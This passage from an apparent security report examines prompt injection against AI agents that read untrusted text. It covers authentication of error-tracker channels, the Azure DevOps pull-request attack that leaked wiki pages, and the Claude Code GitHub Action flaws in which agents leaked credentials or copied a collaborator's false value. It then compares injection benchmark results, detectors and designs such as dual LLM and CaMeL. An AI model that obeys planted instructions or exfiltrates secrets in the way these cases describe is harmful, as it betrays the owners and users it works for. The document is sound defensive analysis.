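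Authentication also makes each attempt take more work. An attacker can send the same forged report to thousands of Sentry projects, but could attack only a few targets if each one required a customer's account.

An account also gives the channel's owner somebody to block or hold responsible. Even a free account helps a little. The one used to plant a title on Cline's tracker didn't reveal who owned it, but it linked the attack to another on New Relic's repository a day earlier. Sentry's customers have less information about who sent an event. In the forum thread *Getting server errors from a server I don't own*, a customer wondered whether somebody had copied their key, a client had forged the server's address, or outdated DNS records were responsible.

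Finally, an owner can filter text by author at reading time only if the author was recorded when the text arrived. GitHub can hide outsiders' issues from an agent only because every issue belongs to an account.

### What each check proves

How much of this an owner gets depends on the kind of check.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public key, such as Sentry's DSN | The sender has a copy of the key | Every visitor's browser has one too |
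| Secret key on a server | The sender is that server, or someone who stole its key | Whose words the server is passing on |
| Free account | Everything under one name comes from the same account | Who owns the account |
| Customer or staff account | The sender can log in as a known person | Whether that person is honest and still controls the account |
| Rate limit | Nothing about the sender | A few hostile messages |
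| Origin check | The request names an approved website | Whether that website's pages really sent it |
| Owner's forwarding server | The report passed through that server | Who sent it there |
| Attestation | A genuine copy of the app sent the data | What the user typed into the app |

Sentry's Allowed Domains setting is an origin check that compares the website named in a request's headers with the owner's list, according to Sentry's *Inbound Filters* (last updated on 4 December 2026). Browsers fill in those headers, so the setting blocks reports from other sites' pages, but other programs can put any value there. When a customer pointed this out in the undated forum thread *Client-side logging and security*, the reply was that there was "not realistically anything we can do to prevent that" and that any key inside an application that runs on the user's device carries the same risk.

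The setting has two further gaps. Sentry always accepts requests that don't name a website, because reports from servers usually don't name one. The list also does nothing until the owner fills it in, because the default allows every domain, according to Sentry's *How do I filter out errors caused by users scraping my site*. Cronitor, a competing monitoring service, has a similar optional limit, described in its *Inbound Filters*.

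Owners get more control by having browsers send reports to the owner's server, which forwards them to Sentry. Sentry's *Options for Wasm*, a page of settings for its browser software, calls this a tunnel and suggests it for getting around ad blockers or controlling which events reach Sentry. A tunnel doesn't authenticate anyone by itself. The developer asbiin, in *laravel-sentry-tunnel*, warns that it lets everyone send messages that seem to come from the owner's server, so a careless tunnel can make a stranger's report look more trustworthy than it would without one. By default, asbiin's package accepts reports only from logged-in users and limits each caller to 300 a minute. The login requirement protects more than the limit does, because an attacker allowed 300 attempts a minute can succeed even if very few of them work.

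The browser still needs the DSN when it uses a tunnel, so the key remains public and a stranger can bypass the tunnel. An owner should be able to prevent this with a custom Sentry filter that drops everything that doesn't come from the forwarding server's internet address. Sentry includes custom filters only in its trial, Business and Enterprise plans.

Attestation comes closest to proving that a crash report is genuine. Apple and Google let a phone app obtain a signed statement that a request comes from an unmodified copy of the app, and the owner's server can check the signature. Google proposed and dropped a similar system for browsers in 2023, after objections that websites could use it to shut out browsers they had not approved. The inbound filters that Sentry lists check details such as the address, error message and browser version, but not attestations. An owner who wanted to check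 attestations would probably have to do so on a forwarding server.

A company's own servers are easier to authenticate because they can keep a key secret. The DSN has an optional secret part that could have served this purpose, but Sentry calls it "effectively deprecated" and says future versions will ignore it. Customers can still separate their servers' reports from their website's. Sentry recommends a project for each, with its own DSN, mainly so that errors reach the right team. The servers' key then never has to appear in a browser. Someone who copied the website's key could not use it to write to the servers' project, and an agent that read only the servers' project would not see the forged reports.

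### The sender and the author

That agent could still read text written by a visitor, because when a server fails on that visitor's input, it often includes the input in its error report. The key identifies the server that sent the report but not the person who wrote the text inside it.

Web logs are the clearest example of this problem. Google's own logging service wrote the entry that contained Tenable's phishing message, and the entry accurately recorded what the visitor's program had sent.

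Sentry's customers can run Relay, a program that processes reports on their way to Sentry. In its default mode, Relay must authenticate itself to Sentry because it fetches the project's settings from there, according to Sentry's *Relay Modes*. This tells Sentry which Relay sent the reports, but not who wrote them. Attestation has the same limit, because a genuine phone app that crashes on something its user typed may include that text in its report.

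One label for a whole record is therefore too coarse. Pandey and Bhujang propose recording where each field came from, which suits logs better because the server can distinguish the fields it copied from the visitor from those it filled in itself. The owner can add this information without authenticating visitors.

In other stores the sender and the author are the same person, and authentication can correctly identify the author, who may still mean harm. The attacker in General Analysis's demonstration on Supabase was a customer of the application who was allowed to open tickets. Knowing which customer it was would have helped the owner only after the agent had copied private data into the ticket.

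### Azure DevOps, where the attacker already had access

A demonstration on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects, shows how much risk remains when writers have accounts. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that the attacker needed access to one project. The researchers put instructions in a pull request's description, in a form the website doesn't display. When a reviewer asked an AI agent to look at the change, Microsoft's MCP server gave the agent the full description, including the hidden part.

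The agent then used the reviewer's permissions to reach a pipeline (an automated build job) in another project that the attacker could not open. It fetched confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them in the attacker's pull request. Microsoft's server already marked text from pipelines and wikis as untrusted, but not pull request descriptions.

Nobody used a false identity in this attack. The author was allowed to write the description, and the reviewer was allowed to read the other project. As with support tickets, the leak came from the difference between their permissions, which stricter authentication of the author would not have reduced.

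Requiring an account did limit the possible attackers to people with access to a project, such as employees and contractors, and anyone who could take over one of their accounts. That is a large improvement on a form open to the whole internet. Accountability is a weaker protection in this case. The pull request named its author, but the reviewer could not see the hidden text, and the agent's requests looked like the reviewer's own. The company would have had no reason to look for the author until it noticed the leak, and a stolen account would have led it to the wrong person.

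The author's identity would have been more useful for deciding what the agent could do. A pull request usually has one main author, so an agent reviewing it could be limited to projects that both the author and the reviewer can open. The agent in this demonstration would then have had no access to the confidential wiki.

### A check that trusted any app

For triage, Cline used Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions. By default, the component checks that whoever starts it has write access to the repository, but in January 2026 RyotaK found that this check let every GitHub App through, whatever its permissions.

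A GitHub App is a program that acts on GitHub under its own name. Anyone can register one, install it on their own repository, and then use it to open issues on any public repository, as any user can. Trusting an app seems reasonable if the repository's administrators installed it, but the component had correctly established only that an app opened the issue. This was no evidence that the project trusted the app or its owner.

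The planted issue looked like an error message. While trying to recover from the supposed error, the agent copied credentials from its own environment into the issue, where the attacker could read them. An attacker could exchange those credentials for a token with write access to the repository's code. Anthropic ran a similar job on the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered code that many other projects run.

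The component has two modes, and one already checked that a human account had started the run. Anthropic's fix added this check to the other mode, so apps can no longer start the component by default. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

RyotaK also found a way to pass off an attacker's text as a trusted person's. Anthropic's example triage job, which anyone could start, held a token that could edit other people's issues. An attacker could trick the agent into revealing the token in a public summary of its work. The attacker could then wait for a maintainer to write an issue asking for Claude's help, and change the text before the agent fetched it. The identity check would pass because the maintainer had created the issue.

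Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and made the component ignore issues and comments edited after the run is triggered. It rated the whole set of flaws 7.8 out of 10. Projects that had copied the example were exposed to the editing attack, but the attack could start only through that unsafe triage job.

The new protection depended on knowing exactly when a run had been triggered, which was also a weakness. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that the company CodeAnt AI reported to Anthropic in August 2026. Suppose a maintainer approves a run at 10:01. At 10:02, a collaborator who may comment and manage labels, but may not change code or start the agent, adds a comment. The component should leave the comment out. But it looked up the time of approval in the issue's current history without checking that the action it found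 was the maintainer's, so the collaborator could make it use a later time and include the comment.

The comment in Jha's test contained no instruction. The maintainer had asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the issue into a file. The collaborator supplied a false value, and the agent wrote it to the file and saved the change to the repository. This happened in every run in which the time moved, and in none of the comparison runs in which it didn't. Jha used local repositories and made-up credentials, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how many projects were exposed. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5, and there was no confirmed fix by 24 August.

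Jha recommends that the component record the exact event the maintainer approved and use that record throughout the run. Like Anthropic's earlier fixes, this is a definite repair for a programming error. Nobody has an equivalent repair for a language model's confusion of instructions with data. All three flaws arose because the component checked who started a run, or who first wrote an issue, and then gave the agent text that this check did not cover. A maintainer's approval protects the agent only if it applies to the exact text the agent will read.

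The identity check is still needed. RyotaK has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system and advises projects not to open the component to outsiders at all, even with few permissions. If the limits on an agent are that unreliable, keeping strangers from starting it matters a lot.

### What a closed channel loses

Requiring a login for crash reports removes some of the most important ones. If the login page breaks, nobody can log in to report it, and a forwarding server that accepts reports only from logged-in users will make the site look healthy.

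Ad blockers already stop many error reports from reaching website owners. IPCheck.ing's *error monitoring* describes a site whose technically minded visitors use so many blockers that most of its error data would silently disappear. The site therefore relays reports through its own server to receive more of them from strangers. Strict authentication would reduce the number of these reports.

Even a weak check can reject genuine reports. Sentry's *How to handle event submission rejected with reason Cors errors* is a help page for customers whose own applications can't submit errors because a domain is missing from the allowed list. A customer who doesn't notice the rejections may assume the application has no errors.

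Someone who runs into a bug once might report it on a public tracker but is unlikely to apply for membership first. GitHub requires a free account, which probably deters some people already.

Complaints are harder to replace, because a person complaining about a member of staff may not want to give their name. A sales form restricted to existing customers would be pointless. These losses would begin as soon as the owner closed the channel, whereas all the known malicious attacks on the kinds of store compared earlier have been on GitHub.

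### Where authentication is worth its cost

Authentication is easiest where the owner controls both ends of the channel. A company's servers can hold a secret key or send from a known address, and the public has no reason to write to a channel meant only for those servers. Sentry suggests a network allowlist for restricting reports from servers. Such a check will stop an outsider from inventing an entire report. The reports can still contain visitors' words, but an outsider who controls only one field has less room to imitate the system's own text.

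Support desks can easily authenticate most of their writers because customers usually have accounts. The owner can also use the account to determine which records the customer is entitled to see, and an agent can work within the same limits. Customers who are locked out, and people who want to stay anonymous, need a separate form. The company could have staff read that form, or give it to an agent that can't look up other customers' records.

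Requiring strict authentication for browser crash reports and sales forms would exclude many of the people meant to submit them. Phone apps are a partial exception, because attestation can stop forged crash reports without requiring a login. Rate limits and origin checks still help against floods and junk, as long as nobody treats a report that passes them as trustworthy.

A public issue tracker can stay open if its owner authenticates the person who starts the agent instead of everyone who writes. Cline could have let anyone post an issue but required a maintainer to approve the final wording of each one before an agent with shell access read it. The maintainers would then have had to read the issues first, which is the work they had hoped to give the agent. For an agent that can only add labels, this review would be more trouble than the mistakes it prevented.

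## Controls on the reading side

An owner who leaves a channel open can still limit what an agent does with the text strangers write there. Some controls depend on the language model detecting a planted instruction, while others still work when it misses one. The difference matters because a stranger can usually submit as many records as they like, which gives the model many chances to miss an instruction.

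### What the model can resist by itself

The easiest control to add is a warning in the agent's prompt. In Tenet's tests, coding agents carried out the forged Sentry advice despite such a warning. Developers still rely heavily on these warnings. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that developers write for their agents. It found that 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software, so those rules worked only as long as the model followed them.

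A developer can also mark the untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends. In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described three ways of doing this, which they called spotlighting. The developer can put markers around the text, insert an unusual character between its words, or encode it so that it no longer looks like ordinary sentences. In their experiments, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%.

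Promptfoo's *LM Security DB*, a catalogue of published attacks, summarises later research in which warnings, spotlighting and keyword filters consistently failed to protect agents that use tools. These defences sometimes made matters worse by distracting the model.

Training has helped more. Developers show a model many examples of retrieved text that contains an instruction, and reward it for continuing the user's task. OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns.

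No developer has made a model immune this way. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a public competition in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and some succeeded against each model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version that Anthropic used in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. A separate test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

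| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
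| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | 5 | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 91.4% |

The Gray Swan figures, which give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, show a large improvement in a short time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test of that model, an attacker's chance of success was 4.7% with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 38% and 99%, so the model must have resisted some attacks no matter how often the attacker tried. The older test used different attacks, so the comparison with Fable 5.1 is rough.

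PromptArmor's results also suggest that newer models resist injection better, since GPT-6 Astra failed much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points each, so the test doesn't show which of the two is safer. Opus 5 did worse in five attempts at PromptArmor's tasks than in 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a score on one test doesn't reliably predict a score on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely to follow some malicious instructions.

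OpenAI's published figure is harder to use because *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports it without the number of attempts. If the remaining 2.87% is the failure rate for one attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

### A score depends on the attacker

When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts is 4.8%, on a benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed which of its safety filters were running, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

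Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, while a version with longer training and more varied attacks succeeded in 90.9%. Anthropic considers this test very generous to the attacker, which was trained on the exact scenarios used. Still, the model and the tasks were the same for both versions, so the older version's low success rate mainly showed that the attacker was weak.

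It is also unclear which model such a score measures. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, the older model handled about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That is a good sign, but the filter may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. Customers use the whole system, and the filter against hacking may have made these attacks more likely to succeed.

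Tests that change the model, task and attacker at once can't separate their effects. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes, based on a study of 14 models, that testers use an attacker that adapts and change only one variable at a time.

### Detectors

The guardrails Shah tried on LogJack missed nearly everything. Detectors of this kind tend to do even worse against an attacker who can revise a text after seeing it fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way, including spotlighting, DataSentinel and Google's Model Armor. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

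Anthropic's detector, which inspects tool output before the model acts on it, reduces the number of successful attacks. The table gives results against the stronger version of Shade, with each model allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detector | Successful attempts, detector | Scenarios breached, no detector | Scenarios breached, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
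| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the detector stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but Shade still succeeded in all 40 scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each. Such a detector helps a lot against a single careless attempt, but against a patient attacker it mainly gives the owner more time and a better chance of noticing the attack.

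Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have less knowledge of the target and fewer attempts than Shade, and that repeated failures make them easier to detect. This is fair for a company's private error tracker, where an outsider can't see whether the agent refused. The argument is weaker for public projects such as Cline, which an attacker can copy and practise on, as Khan did.

In Claude Code, Anthropic now combines the detector by default with a second classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls, so an attack has to pass both. In a test of 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded against this combination. With all the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in ten scenarios. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is good evidence of how the combination handles attacks already in circulation,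 but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has studied the two classifiers.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that research since 2024 has converged on enforcing security outside the model. AIOpsShield and GitHub's integrity filter do this by keeping strangers' text away from the agent. When an agent has to use that text, a developer can split the work between two models.

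Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. One model, the privileged model, can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of today's support tickets by email:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and asks the controller to fetch the tickets.
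2. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, such as `$tickets`. It tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$tickets`. The controller gives the tickets to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$summary`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to email `$summary` to the employee.
5. The controller replaces the name with the text and sends the message.

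A planted instruction can take over the quarantined model completely, and the summary may then be false or contain a phishing link. But the instruction can't add a recipient or open the customer database, because the model that chooses the tools never reads it.

The protection is weaker when a step depends on a detail from the untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the invoice that the customer requested in ticket 12. The quarantined model has to extract an address and an invoice number from the ticket, and an attacker could have supplied the number of another customer's invoice. The agent would then send that invoice, even though it carried out the correct steps in the correct order.

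### How CaMeL tracks each value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system designed to deal with this problem. The privileged model uses only the user's request to write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program line by line. As before, a quarantined model extracts details from untrusted text.

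The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it. A value computed from two others inherits the records of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records of the values involved against rules the owner has written.

In the invoice example, the records would show that the address came from ticket 12 and that the invoice belongs to a different customer. If the owner allows invoices to go only to the customer being billed, the interpreter stops the email or asks the employee. The attacker can't change this through the ticket's wording, because the interpreter is ordinary software that doesn't process the meaning of the text. Hardy's solution for the confused compiler was similar.

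CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions, with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The difference is small for such a strict design, but it is an average over tasks whose steps a planner can mostly write down in advance. CaMeL can't properly handle a request to do whatever an email asks, because its planner never sees the email. The owner also has to write the rules, and a bad rule blocks legitimate work or lets an attack through.

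CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but not whether a summary is true. If a ticket contains a lie, CaMeL will correctly record the ticket as the source, but the lie can still appear in the summary.

Shah and Kathrotia describe other systems that attach labels to text. One of them, RTBAS, prevented all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. It uses a model to decide which earlier text an action depends on, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target such checks. Microsoft's FIDES hides sensitive tool results behind variables, much as the controller does with `$tickets`.

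Labels are also hard to maintain during long jobs, because agents shorten their history by summarising it. If the software gives a summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, one stranger's comment can make an agent's whole history untrusted, but if it drops the label, the stranger's words gain the owner's authority. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of systems that merge an agent's saved memories, in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

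### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences. The examples in the table apply the patterns to the kinds of store discussed here.

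| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It matches a customer's question to one of ten prepared replies |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | It reads today's leads, then emails a summary to the sales manager |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each item and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | It counts how many reviews mention slow delivery |
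| Dual LLM | One model reads without tools and another acts without reading | It emails a summary of support tickets |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the system fetches any data | CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the model's context once a step no longer needs it | It turns a customer's question into a database search, then writes the answer from the results alone |

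Most of these patterns still let a stranger influence the content of the result. In the sales example, a hostile lead can corrupt the summary, but the summary goes only to the manager. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

### Limiting the damage

Owners can also reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, whichever design they use. In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI compared the most effective attacks to social engineering and advised designing systems to limit the effects of a successful manipulation, according to the security vendor Penligent.

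Narrow credentials are the most dependable limit because another system enforces them whatever the model does. If an agent's database account can read only one table, the agent can't use that account to read another, even if injected text tells it to. Credentials don't prevent misuse within their limits, though, and owners often make them broader than necessary for convenience. A sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the agent's commands, but the agent can still misuse any service it has permission to contact.

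An owner can restrict an agent to sending data only to approved destinations. Salesforce's experience shows that the restriction has to cover every tool, including email and DNS lookups. An approved destination can still be public, as in GitLost, where the agent needed only permission to post a comment.

Human approval can catch what a fixed rule misses, if the person sees enough to judge. People will read requests less carefully as an agent makes more of them, so owners should require approval only for the few actions they can't undo.

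The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, helps an owner decide when such limits are necessary. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta says an agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval.

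The limit to one session works only if nothing carries over to the next. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites, so starting a new session would not have protected it.

### An agent that files bugs from public feedback

Suppose a company has a public feedback form for its phone app, and an agent reads new entries and files bugs in its developers' private tracker. In the simplest version, one agent reads the form, searches and edits the whole tracker, and can browse the web, so it has all three of Meta's properties.

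A stranger could submit three kinds of hostile text: an order for the agent to send private bug reports to an outside address, a claim that the security team has asked for an existing bug to be closed, or a false report that the app crashes when someone uploads a photo.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A well-trained model, with the feedback marked as untrusted | Most direct orders | Some orders after repeated attempts, the false claim about the security team, and the false crash report |
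| A detector | More of the direct orders | Reworded orders and both false claims |
| A reading model with no tools, which can only choose answers from fixed lists | Any route for a stranger's words to reach the part that acts | A wrong choice from the lists |
| A filing program that can only create bugs, at most 20 a day | Reading, editing or closing existing bugs, and large floods | Up to 20 false bugs a day, which may crowd out real ones |
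| No connections to outside addresses | Sending data directly to the attacker | Misuse of the tracker itself |
| A developer who reproduces each crash before anyone changes the code | Changes based on a crash that doesn't happen | The developer's wasted time |

Limiting the reading model's possible answers makes the largest difference. If the model must choose one of five problem types, one of 20 app screens and one of three severity levels, it has 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 possible answers. An attacker who controls the model completely can make it give any of these, but none is an order to send data or close a bug. The filing program can only turn the answer into a bug report. The owner doesn't have to estimate how often the model resists attacks, because even if every attack succeeded, the only result would be incorrect bug reports.

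The false crash report passes every control except the last. It contains no instructions, asks for no access, and is the kind of report the form is meant to collect. The employee who used to read and file feedback would have accepted it too, and a developer would have wasted a morning on it.

The harm stays that small only if a person reads the report next. If the company connects a coding agent to the tracker, an agent that can change the app receives a false report that now looks like a bug filed by the company's own system. Tenet's demonstration with Seer worked much the same way. The filing program should therefore label each bug as an unconfirmed report from the public, in a field that neither model can edit. The coding agent should have to reproduce the crash before it proposes a change. It must not be able to open the original feedback, because that would expose an agent with tools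 to the stranger's full text.

### What strict separation costs

One objection to this design is that it throws away most of what makes a language model useful. A bug report reduced to "crash, photo upload, severe" leaves out what the user did just before the crash, which a developer often needs to fix the bug. The reading model might also find something that fits none of the 20 screens. A conventional form with three menus could collect the same information without any AI.

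The company can recover some of the lost detail by giving developers a link to the original words, displayed as plain text, which people can read safely enough. The agent still sorts the entries for them. Because a model reads the entries, users can describe a problem in their own way and in any language, which a form with menus would not allow. But developers now have to read the entries too, so the agent saves them less work than an unrestricted one would.

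Planning an agent's steps in advance lowers performance only modestly on jobs with predictable steps, as CaMeL's seven-point loss suggests. It lowers performance much more when the agent is investigating an unfamiliar fault, because what the agent reads in an error report determines what it should look at next, so no planner can write the steps in advance. For this work, the owner has to let the agent read the report and restrict its actions instead. The agent could investigate in a sandbox with no credentials and no outside connections, then propose a change for a developer to review. It might still waste time on a forged error or propose a bad fix, but it could not have downloaded Tenet's package or passed on a developer's keys.

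Better models weaken the case for separation where mistakes are easy to fix. If Fable 5.1 mislabels an issue once in a thousand attacks, a maintainer can correct the label. But when an agent has access to a company's customer records or release credentials, one successful attack may be enough, and the attacker can keep trying. The failure rate there must be far lower than for labels, and no published test of a model has come close to showing a rate that low.
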